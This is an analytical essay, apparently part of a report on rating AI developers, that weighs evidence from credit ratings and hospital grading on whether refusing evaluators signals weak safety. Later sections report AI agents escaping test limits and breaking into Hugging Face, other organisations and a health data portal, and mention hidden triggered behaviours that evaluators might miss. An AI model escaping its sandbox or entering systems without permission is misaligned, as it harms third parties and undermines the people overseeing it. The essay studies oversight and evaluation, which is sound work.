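Default rates can help separate deserved low ratings from overly harsh ones. Suppose an agency gives the same middling grade to 200 borrowers, half of whom asked to be rated. If the agency is equally strict with both groups, about as many borrowers should default in each. If ten of those that asked default and only four of the others do, the agency was too harsh on the borrowers that hadn't asked.

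Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010), in *Rating opaque borrowers*, used defaults between 1996 and 2006 to test ratings of borrowers outside the United States. They found strong evidence that the agencies had been too cautious in rating banks, and more opaque banks seemed to be rated further below what they deserved. Caution may also have played a role for industrial firms, but they couldn't rule out self-selection. They couldn't rule it out for insurers either, and had too little data to say more.

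Van Roy (2013), in *Is There a Difference Between Solicited and Unsolicited Bank Ratings*, reached a similar conclusion about banks by another method. He compared banks with similar observable characteristics in two samples, one rated by Fitch and the other by Standard & Poor's. Unsolicited ratings were still lower, and self-selection by better banks did not seem to explain the gap. Van Roy attributes it to the agencies' reliance on public information. If he is right, a bank could raise its unsolicited rating by publishing more, without becoming safer.

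Evidence from share prices points the other way. In *Are unsolicited ratings biased?*, Byoun, Fulkerson and colleagues (2014) found that shares in firms that hadn't asked for a rating did badly over the long run, while there was no significant effect after new solicited ratings. If agencies had been too harsh on the firms that hadn't asked, those firms should have done better afterwards than their ratings suggested. Byoun and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't fit the theory of excessive caution, and so favours self-selection. But share prices are a less direct test than defaults, because they also depend on what investors had expected.

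The third explanation, pressure to pay, is harder to test because it concerns the agency's motives. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an agency that can misreport a borrower's quality and rate borrowers that haven't asked, but wants investors to trust it. In the model, issuing some low unsolicited ratings makes the agency's threat to borrowers credible, which lets it charge higher fees. It also shows investors that the agency doesn't flatter everyone.

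In the model, an agency that uses low ratings to threaten unwilling borrowers still rates them fairly. Unsolicited ratings are lower on average because borrowers pay for all the favourable ratings, so only the unfavourable ones are unsolicited, and those are accurate. Evidence that a rater wants to punish refusals is therefore not enough to establish whether its grades are wrong.

Gibert (2020), in *Solicited versus unsolicited ratings*, found that unsolicited ratings were lower for financial firms but higher for governments. A general policy of punishing borrowers that don't pay for ratings can't explain the higher ratings for governments, but self-selection can explain both results if the governments that don't ask for a rating are mostly strong ones. A rich country with a long record of repaying its debts has little to gain from paying an agency to confirm that it is creditworthy.

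Poon, Byoun and Gibert mostly support self-selection as the explanation, while Bannier and Van Roy support caution in the case of banks. Both explanations can be true, because a bank that refuses to cooperate may be somewhat weaker than average and still deserve a better grade than it gets.

### The European rule on unsolicited ratings

Before 2004, credit agencies typically didn't say whether a borrower had asked for its rating, so investors couldn't adjust for any bias. The European Union's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies requires an agency to identify any unsolicited rating as unsolicited. The agency must also state prominently whether the borrower took part in the rating process, and whether the agency had access to the borrower's accounts and other relevant internal documents. Since 2013, it has also had to show unsolicited ratings in a different colour.

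The rule treats participation and access as separate facts. A borrower could answer an agency's questions and still withhold its internal documents, so an investor learns more from a statement on each than from a single combined one. The rule doesn't require the agency to explain why a borrower didn't participate, and the agency may not know.

The rule also leaves agencies free to grade as cautiously as they like, but investors can see which ratings to question.

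### Health plans that stopped publishing their scores

In the late 1990s, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit, collected data on the quality of health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which are US insurers that provide care through a set network of doctors and hospitals. The measures included how many women had a mammogram and how many children were vaccinated. An HMO could give NCQA its data and then decline to have its scores published.

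McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, used NCQA's databases for 1997, 1998 and 1999 to test whether an HMO's score in one year predicted that it would stop publishing its scores the next. According to HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002), HMOs in the bottom third in 1997 were three to four times more likely than others to stop publishing in 1998. HMOs in the bottom third in 1998 were almost six times more likely to stop in 1999.

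The Los Angeles Times' *HMO Quality Ratings Distorted, Study Finds* reported that a quarter to a half of the HMOs that had published their scores withheld them the next year. Public Citizen, a consumer group that publicised the research, listed 228 HMOs that withdrew their scores in 1998 and 1999.

This is stronger evidence about silence than a comparison of cooperative and uncooperative organisations at a single point in time. McCormick and colleagues knew each HMO's score before it went silent, so silence could not have lowered the score. In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, silence accounts for part of a silent company's low grade.

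Even so, the HMOs that withdrew were often not bad ones. If HMOs in the bottom third withdrew six times as often as the others, they made up 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, of those that withdrew, and the better two-thirds made up the other 25%. If the bottom third withdrew only three times as often, the better HMOs made up 40%.

The published average also becomes misleading when the worst performers withdraw. Suppose six HMOs score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, for an average of 65. If the two worst stop publishing, the published average rises to 75, although no patient gets better care. David Himmelstein, one of the researchers, made this point in a statement posted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, and argued that the true quality of care in American HMOs could not be known. Stanford's transparency index had the same weakness in 2024, when it scored only companies that agreed to take part.

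NCQA disputed the finding and called its system "effective", according to The Harvard Crimson. Critics quoted by HealthDay objected that the data were old. Their age could make the finding a poor guide to HMOs in 2002, but it doesn't undermine the link between low scores and later withdrawal in the years studied.

Later research also found differences between HMOs that published their scores and those that didn't. *Study questions whether competition among HMOs will inherently improve care quality*, a summary of a 2005 paper by Scanlon, Swaminathan, Chernew and colleagues, reports that HMOs with public data did significantly better on both clinical measures and surveys of members' experience. Researchers could make this comparison because many HMOs that kept their scores from the public had still handed in the data. Jung, for example, used HMOs that withheld their scores as a control group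 in *The impact of information disclosure on quality of care in HMO markets*, a study of 1,062 annual HMO records.

### Competition as a reason for silence

Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, looked for reasons other than bad quality why an HMO might not disclose. She found that HMOs disclosed less than the theory of unravelling predicts. After she accounted for costs and demand, disclosure rates were lower in highly competitive markets.

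Competition may not force companies to prove their quality. Jin's explanation is that HMOs use disclosure to set themselves apart from their competitors. Imagine two HMOs of similar quality in one city. If both publish their scores, customers see that they are nearly the same and choose the cheaper one, so both have to cut prices. If only one publishes, it can attract customers who care about quality while the other attracts those who care more about price, so the HMO that doesn't publish may be only slightly worse than its rival.

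An HMO's silence can therefore depend on what its competitors do as well as on its own quality. Among AI developers, Anthropic presents itself as especially concerned with safety, so a competitor might reasonably decide to focus on price or speed. Its silence would then reflect badly on its priorities, but would be weaker evidence that it was hiding a danger it had found.

### How Leapfrog graded hospitals that declined its survey

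The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit founded in 2000, runs a voluntary survey of hospitals and gives most general hospitals a safety grade from A to F twice a year. The grade uses up to 22 measures. Ten cover outcomes, such as infections and falls, and make up half of the grade. The other twelve cover a hospital's practices and structure, such as whether it has enough specialist doctors in intensive care.

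Leapfrog still gets outcome data for hospitals that decline its survey. Five of the ten outcome measures always come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. For the other five, Leapfrog uses CMS data if the hospital hasn't supplied its own figures.

Practices are harder to rate because the government has no data on many of them. Until 2024, if a hospital had no recent survey score for hand hygiene or either of two computer systems for preventing drug errors, Leapfrog gave it the average score of similar hospitals. Leapfrog came to see this as an undeserved benefit for hospitals with something to hide. From fall 2024, it gave hospitals without a recent score the points for "Limited Achievement", the lowest performance category in the survey.

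Leapfrog Group's *Final Updates to the Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Methodology for Fall 2024* (2024) reports that hospitals that took part in its survey only in some years performed worse than those that took part every year. It adds that a hospital whose performance had dropped might skip the survey to conceal the drop. Because participants had 78% of the beds in eligible hospitals, Leapfrog also argued that declining was "itself a data point".

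Leapfrog's formula determines the size of the penalty. Each measure adds *w*(*x* − *m*)/*s* to the total, where *w* is the measure's weight, *x* is the hospital's score on that measure, *m* is the national average and *s* is the standard deviation, which shows how widely hospitals differ. Leapfrog then adds 3, so a hospital that is average on everything scores 3. Most hospitals score between 1 and 4.

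Three other measures of a hospital's practices have no substitute source. If a hospital declines the survey, Leapfrog leaves them out and spreads their weight over the rest of that half of the grade. This raises the weight of the four measures with assigned scores. Leapfrog Group's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) gives the weights, averages and standard deviations for spring 2026, which can be used to estimate what the 2024 rule would cost:

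| Measure | Score assigned to a silent hospital | National average | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer system for ordering drugs | 15 | 83.6 | −0.17 |
| Bar codes for giving drugs | 25 | 86.1 | −0.17 |
| Hand hygiene | 15 | 78.2 | −0.11 |
| Specialist doctors in intensive care | 5 | 69.0 | −0.13 |

Together, the four assigned scores would lower a hospital's total by 0.58 compared with average scores. Leapfrog already gave hospitals that did not respond the low score for intensive care before 2024, so the new rule accounts for about 0.45 of this drop. The penalty could easily change a letter grade, even for a hospital whose patients do no worse than average.

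### The Florida ruling

Five South Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare sued Leapfrog in April 2025. They had stopped answering its survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, and one hospital's chief executive said they had needed the resources elsewhere. The hospitals had Cs and Ds before the 2024 rule, and at least four of them dropped by one or more letter grades after it.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) ruled that Leapfrog's method was unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer law and had "no scientific basis". The judge, Donald Middlebrooks, accepted that giving non-participating hospitals an average score had been a real problem, but found that Leapfrog had replaced those averages with arbitrary low scores. No participating hospital had received "Limited Achievement" on all four measures, yet Leapfrog assigned that result to hospitals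 for which it had no information on those measures.

The trial also produced evidence of pressure on hospitals to take part. A member of Leapfrog's advisory panel had called the larger penalty "a simple business decision". The survey is free, but hospitals with good grades can pay to use Leapfrog's logos in their marketing. A financial motive doesn't prove that the grades were wrong, as the credit model shows. The better argument against them is that Leapfrog had no evidence that these hospitals were among the worst on all four measures.

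Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, strongly disagreed with the ruling in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (2026). She argues that the disputed rule was unlikely to have changed the hospitals' overall grades, and that Leapfrog's and government data show the hospitals harming patients. She also warns that the ruling puts published ratings in every industry at risk. The ruling is one district judge's decision under one state's law, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. Leapfrog has appealed (*Notice of Appeal*, 2026), and in June the same judge turned down a further request from Leapfrog about the ruling, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026).

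The hospitals' court victory doesn't show that they are safe either. Stet News' *Tenet's 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) reports that other raters, including the federal government, also gave Tenet's local hospitals poor marks. A flawed way of scoring missing evidence can still produce a low grade for an organisation that deserves one. To find out whether a hospital deserved its grade, a patient has to look at evidence that doesn't depend on the survey.

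In spring 2026, Leapfrog stopped grading hospitals that had skipped both its 2024 and 2025 surveys, about 450 in all. The health reporter Paige Twenter writes that these hospitals have a red "Declined to Respond" notice instead. This avoids invented scores, but patients lose a summary of the government data on infections and deaths, which Leapfrog could still have graded.

Leapfrog's labels for individual measures are more precise. It uses "Declined to Report" when a hospital has withheld information, and "Not Available" when there is no result for another reason, such as the hospital not offering the service or having treated too few patients. The AI Safety Index's "No public mention" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

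### Did silent hospitals have worse results?

*Factors associated with participation in the Leapfrog Groups annual survey* (Zikos and Kato, 2025) compared 273 hospitals that answered Leapfrog's survey with 168 that didn't, across five Midwestern states.

Before adjustment, the hospitals that answered the survey had worse results. More of their patients died within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke, more developed blood infections, and the average stay was about a third of a day longer. But these hospitals were also larger, with an average of 261 beds compared with 168, and more likely to be major teaching hospitals. After Zikos and Kato adjusted for such differences, answering the survey was no longer significantly linked to any of these results.

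Many hospitals most likely refused because they lacked staff and time. Zikos and Kato estimate that completing the survey can take over 40 hours and may require data specialists. Anyone who assumed that hospitals that didn't respond were hiding something would have misjudged many small ones.

The study has a serious weakness, because the data on survey answers are from fall 2024 while the data on deaths end in 2018. If a hospital got worse after 2018 and then stopped answering, the study wouldn't show it. Finding no significant link also doesn't prove that there is none. Still, the result doesn't support Leapfrog's decision to treat hospitals that don't answer as if they were among the worst.

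Zikos and Kato also cite earlier research on the survey answers. Kernisan and colleagues found no significant relationship between hospitals' safety scores from the survey and patient deaths. Smith and colleagues found that hospitals' self-assessments were more favourable than public data on their results. If self-reported practices are weak predictors of outcomes, a rater should be careful about giving much credit for them, even to organisations that cooperate fully.

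### What carries over to AI developers

The evidence on banks is the most relevant to rating AI developers from public information, because AI developers are also opaque. Agencies were harshest on the most opaque banks, and a panel rating AI developers may make the same mistake when much of the information is missing. The panel can't correct for this by giving every uncooperative company a fixed bonus, because the studies of credit and health plans also found weaker organisations among those that didn't take part.

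AI raters don't sell grades to developers the way credit agencies sell ratings, so they have less reason to use low grades to win paying customers. They may still want more developers to take part, just as Leapfrog wanted more hospitals to take part in its free survey.

A rater could repeat McCormick's test on AI developers by checking whether those with low scores later stop cooperating. Stanford's transparency index allows a crude version of this test. Of the 14 companies that wrote reports in 2024, seven did not write one in 2025. The team still scored two of those seven, Anthropic and Mistral, which had earned 51 and 55 points in 2024. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had earned less, between 41 and 49, and all wrote reports again. This doesn't match the pattern among HMOs, but two companies are far too few to rule it out, and the index measures openness, not safety.

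The small number of developers would remain a problem even with perfect records. Four of the nine developers in the Summer 2026 safety index did not answer the survey. Suppose that answering has no connection with safety, and that two of the nine later have a serious accident. The chance that both are among the four that did not answer is 4/9 × 3/8, or 17%, so nobody could infer much if that happened. At least three developers would need to have serious accidents before such a pattern could meet even the modest 5% threshold usually used for statistical significance, since the chance that all three are among those four is 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7, or just under 5%.

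Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an accident. A default or a death within 30 days is fairly easy to define and count, but AI developers have no equivalent outcome. If researchers counted reported incidents, they would penalise companies that watch their models closely and publish what goes wrong. They would also find more incidents at companies with more users. The catastrophic harms that worry many raters have not happened, so researchers cannot check grades against them.

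Credit agencies and Leapfrog also have better public evidence to use when an organisation won't cooperate. A bank that won't talk to an agency usually still publishes audited accounts, and a hospital that ignores Leapfrog still has infection rates in government files. An AI developer's testing before release leaves no comparable record unless the developer publishes one, so a rater has less evidence for judging whether a silent developer deserves its low grade.

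## Why have AI developers withheld access, and does refusal go with worse safety?

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first, although American bodies had access. This is the clearest recent refusal, and the US government probably had more to do with it than Anthropic's own safety practices did. Developers can also refuse for reasons that suggest carelessness, such as a rushed release. Whether developers that refuse are less safe overall remains unknown. Counts of known incidents can't settle the question, because the companies with the best-known incidents also look hard for them and publish much of what they find.

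### Mythos 5.1

Until the summer of 2026, the UK institute had good access to Anthropic's models. A minister said in House of Lords proceedings on 16 June 2026 that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to the Mythos and Fable models before their release. That same month, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both.

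On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners can use. According to ITPro, Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

Accounts of the refusal differ. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that scrutinises AI developers. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access". If so, Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, not just the UK institute.

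Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to give more "domestic and international partners" access. This suggests the government had a say in who received the model, but doesn't show whether the government or Anthropic first proposed leaving out foreigners.

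### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. Business Standard reports in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

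The official's claim is hard to check. The UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, which fits the policy only if American agencies had finished with Astra first. The government has kept its framework for reviewing models confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president on 9 September to publish it. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) had asked the administration to clarify within 30 days its policy on limiting access.

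It's also unclear which models the institute didn't get access to. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three on 22 September (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), but neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had withheld them. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It isn't clear whether the White House made its request before Mythos 5.1 launched, so the request may not explain that refusal.

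The US government then changed its mind. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give the institute early access. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also spoke of working to "retain" access, which leaves unclear whether the institute had lost it.

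Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap began at least three weeks earlier for Mythos 5.1, and there may have been no gap for some other models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could change this.

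### Gemini 2.5 and the companies with blank entries

Research Professional News reported in May 2024 that a committee of British MPs considered the institute's lack of access to developers' future models a "major concern".

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish the safety documents. In August, TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking the promises it made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Google maintained that it was keeping them. Publishing late is a different failing from refusing access, because an evaluator can test a model in time even if the developer is slow to write up the results. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, readers had no way to check whether that had happened.

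Google DeepMind later gave the UK institute access to Gemini 3 before its release. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. Narayan replied in writing that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities. The public may therefore not find out that a developer has refused the institute, or give credit to one that has cooperated.

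The AI Safety Index's blank entries for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral don't show that any of them refused. *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (longform.social, 2026) reports that xAI signed an agreement with CAISI in May 2026, almost two years after Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar ones. The UK institute has tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which didn't require DeepSeek's permission because the weights are open. It's unclear whether any evaluator has asked Mistral for pre-release access.

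### Which reasons point to a weaker developer?

By Bayes' rule, a refusal is evidence of weak safety only if developers with weak safety refuse more often than those with strong safety. Whether they do depends on why developers refuse.

A developer that withholds access at a government's request gives little reason for suspicion. The White House made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two highest grades in the AI Safety Index, so a refusal for this reason is, if anything, a slightly good sign. The same reasoning applies to national rules such as the June export restrictions, which target a model's abilities and the user's nationality, however careful the developer has been. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how officials increasingly treat AI models as a matter of national security. If this continues, governments may cause more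 refusals.

A government request is still a weaker excuse for refusing access than a rule would be. A developer that valued the UK institute's tests could have postponed its release until both governments had finished testing. While the US framework stays confidential, a developer can also blame the US government for a refusal it wanted anyway.

Concern about trade secrets may deter strong developers from granting access more than it deters weak ones. Anthropic has explained this reason for withholding information in unusual detail. It let METR examine internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

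Byrne asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, White refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence, and again asked for the full report by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

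Byrne has a good point, since Anthropic already trusts some government bodies with sensitive material. *What we know about US stress tests*, published by teiss, reports that Anthropic gave CAISI unreleased models and detailed documentation. Trade secrets are an even weaker reason to refuse an ordinary test before release, because an evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model learns little about how the company built it.

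A developer that takes security seriously might also refuse an evaluator that a careless developer would let in, because every evaluator with deep access is one more target for thieves. The risk is greatest with a capable model that has relaxed safeguards, like Mythos 5.1. But RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several ways to reduce the risk, along with a matrix that matches types of access to their risks. Security is also a less convincing reason for turning away an evaluator that has already tested the developer's earlier models, as the UK institute had.

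Withholding access to save time is a worse sign about a developer's safety. Outside evaluation takes time, and a developer that has planned its release around safety testing is more likely to have time for it. Careful developers also face pressure from competitors, but they probably give in to it less often.

Cost mainly discourages small developers. They may also have fewer safety staff, so refusals on grounds of cost could be associated with weaker safety even when the developer isn't hiding anything. In the study of American hospitals, the link between answering a survey and patients' results disappeared after adjustment, partly because of a similar difference in size.

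A developer that has done no safety testing of its own may refuse because it has no staff who could work with an evaluator. This reason is almost by definition more common among developers with weak safety practices.

Fear of what evaluators might find is the reason for refusal that should worry readers most, and no company is likely to admit to it. It probably doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, although a suspicious reader might think so because the institute had published a blog post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Anthropic gave American bodies access to Mythos 5.1. On 9 September it also promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A company afraid of the results would probably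 have done neither.

Developers with weaker safety should usually refuse more often out of fear of the results, because they have more faults to hide. But a careful developer that has found a serious fault may be more nervous than a careless one that never looked. A developer that fears the results can cite secrecy or security instead, so readers can't take the stated reasons at face value.

### Incidents at companies that work with evaluators

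The best-known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which both work with outside evaluators. If developers that refuse outside evaluation are more dangerous, one might instead expect them to have the worst incidents.

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. MPs raised the escape with Narayan in House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) cites a report that nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). CNA's *White House asks OpenAI,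 Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health data portal in June.

These incidents count against both companies, which failed to contain their agents even though they worked with outside evaluators. But the incidents don't show that companies open to evaluation are more dangerous than those that refuse it.

One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic have more capable agents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A less skilled agent is less likely to get into someone else's system, even if its developer has contained it badly. This protection may not last, because the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months the institute measured for most of 2025.

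The testing also created some of the danger. The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed all happened during cybersecurity tests. A developer that never tests its models' hacking skills can't have this kind of accident, but it also won't learn what its models can do before its customers do.

Companies also differ in how hard they look. A developer will notice an agent's break-in only if it keeps records of what the agent does and somebody checks them. It then has to decide whether to publish what it found. An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison:

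| | Developer that looks and reports | Developer that rarely does either |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in a year | 4 | 8 |
| Share that the developer notices | 75% | 25% |
| Share of those that it publishes | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents the public knows about | 3 | 1 |

The second developer has twice as many incidents, but the public knows of only a third as many.

### A clean record at a silent company

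A developer that stays silent can't count on keeping every incident secret, because victims can disclose them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Australian officials revealed the breach of the health portal about three months after it happened. But a victim has to notice the break-in and trace it to the right company, and there is no outside victim when an agent misbehaves only on its developer's own servers.

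A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when incidents are more likely to become public. Suppose a reader thinks a silent developer is equally likely to be safe, with no serious incidents in a year, or unsafe, with three. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming public, an unsafe developer has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, chance of a clean record. A clean record then lowers the probability that the developer is unsafe only from 50% to 42%. If each incident had a 70% chance of becoming public, a clean record would lower the probability to about 3%.

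A clean record is therefore better evidence about public harms than about harms inside the company. When xAI's Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people, anyone could see the results, so xAI's silence towards raters did little to hide the problem. But if an agent had deleted files on xAI's servers, nobody outside the company would have known.

American companies may soon have to report more. On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times. If the duty applies only to American companies, the comparison with DeepSeek and Mistral will be less fair, because the American companies will have even more known incidents.

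### What about ten developers can show

Tests by outsiders are a better measure than incident counts, because testers can give every model the same tasks. Developers that use outside evaluators before release do better on these tests. In CAISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models complied with dangerous requests more often than American models did. But DeepSeek and Z.ai are also Chinese companies that release open weights, and with so few developers to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to their approach to outside evaluation.

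Even a large difference in accident rates would be hard to detect among ten developers. Suppose five refuse outside evaluation and five allow it, and each that refuses has a 40% chance of a serious accident in a given year, compared with 20% for each of the others. In about 36% of years, the developers that refuse would have no more accidents than the others. The difference would be statistically significant in only about 3% of years, even under a lenient test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, with a 5% threshold).

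Developers also change whether they give access. In 2026, the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, and by December Anthropic again described its work with the institute as an important collaboration. A researcher who labelled each company only once would have put Anthropic in a different group in June than in September. Some reversals, like those of the US government, are unrelated to the developer's safety practices.

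The public evidence from these companies doesn't show whether refusal goes with worse safety, better safety, or neither. It does justify distinguishing between individual refusals. A refusal that a government asked for is little evidence about the developer. More suspicion is warranted when a developer can't explain why it refused a clear request from an evaluator it has no reason to distrust.

### A study that could do better

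Researchers could learn more by studying each model release separately, since a company may allow testing of one model and refuse it for the next. Evaluators would file every request for access in a register kept by a neutral body, before they knew the developer's answer. Each entry would list the model, the level of access requested, the developer's reply and any government intervention. Researchers could then distinguish developers that refused from those that nobody had asked. The register could stay confidential for a year or two, which might satisfy governments that don't want to comment on current tests.

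After each release, a separate team would give every model the same tests. These could measure how well each model's safeguards resist jailbreaks and whether it stays out of systems it has no permission to enter. The testers wouldn't know which models had undergone outside evaluation before release, so this couldn't influence their judgement. The researchers would also count incidents reported by victims, because those depend less on the developer's honesty. They would adjust for the model's abilities and how many people use it.

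Such a study would need many model releases. If serious incidents later occurred in 20% of the models that outsiders had tested and 40% of the others, researchers would need about 80 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten developers that each released four models a year, and refused access to half of them, would take four years to release enough. The study would probably have to run longer, because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. Researchers could get an answer sooner by comparing test scores instead of incidents, since every model gets a score but most won't have a serious incident.

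The researchers would also have to separate two explanations for any link they found. Careless developers may refuse more often, or refusal may itself make a model less safe because nobody finds the faults an evaluator would have caught. Government-imposed refusals can help show which explanation is right, because the developer didn't choose to refuse. If models withheld at a government's request were as safe as the same developers' other models, but models that developers chose to withhold were less safe, refusal would be a sign of a careless developer, and the missing test would matter less.

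The September episode is too small for this comparison. It involved at most a few models from two developers, and US authorities still planned to test those models, so it could show only what difference the UK institute's tests make.

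## Does access on the developer's terms deserve a better mark?

A developer that lets outsiders test its models deserves a better mark than one that refuses without good reason, but how much better depends on the terms. Developers mostly set the terms. They decide which versions of a model an evaluator sees and for how long, and they often have a say in what the evaluator publishes. If a rating records only whether a developer allows access, one that gives evaluators a few days with a nearly finished product gets the same credit as one that gives them months inside the company.

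### What access consists of

Arrangements between developers and outside evaluators differ in six main ways:

- Model versions. An evaluator may get only the finished product, or also a helpful-only model and earlier checkpoints.
- Time. A few days are enough for ready-made tests. Designing new tests, and repeating those that went wrong, takes weeks.
- Information. The developer may explain its safeguards, training data and own test results, or tell the evaluator almost nothing.
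- Payment. METR takes no money for its risk assessments but accepts access and tokens (in effect, free use of the models) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its outside testers, whatever they conclude.
- Choice of evaluator. The developer normally chooses. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, also leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments to developers.
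- Publication. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR had to get OpenAI's approval before it published the review.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combine the first three into levels of access. Each level includes everything in the level before it:

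| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Evaluators put questions to the model, including helpful-only versions and checkpoints. They can read its reasoning and switch off filters. | Broad topics in the training data, the system prompt, and how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | They can also retrain the model on their own data and see how likely it was to choose each word. | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
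| AL3 ("white-box") | They can also inspect and change the model's internal workings. | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access mainly reduces the risk of missing something. An evaluator who can only ask questions can try only a tiny share of the possible ones, so a hidden behaviour that needs an unusual trigger may not show up. Retraining the model or looking inside it can reveal such behaviour. Time and depth of access can't fully replace each other, because an extra month of questions may still miss the trigger, and a week leaves little time to study the model's internals.

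Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out details of the model's size and design, which competitors would like to know. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage such risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and having evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies.

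### The European code's duty and its exceptions

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to use independent evaluators for a model unless it is about as safe as one already proven safe, or they can't find anyone qualified.

The code also asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access without fully defining it. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum the code requires, but accept that other readings are possible. According to them, the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get less time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

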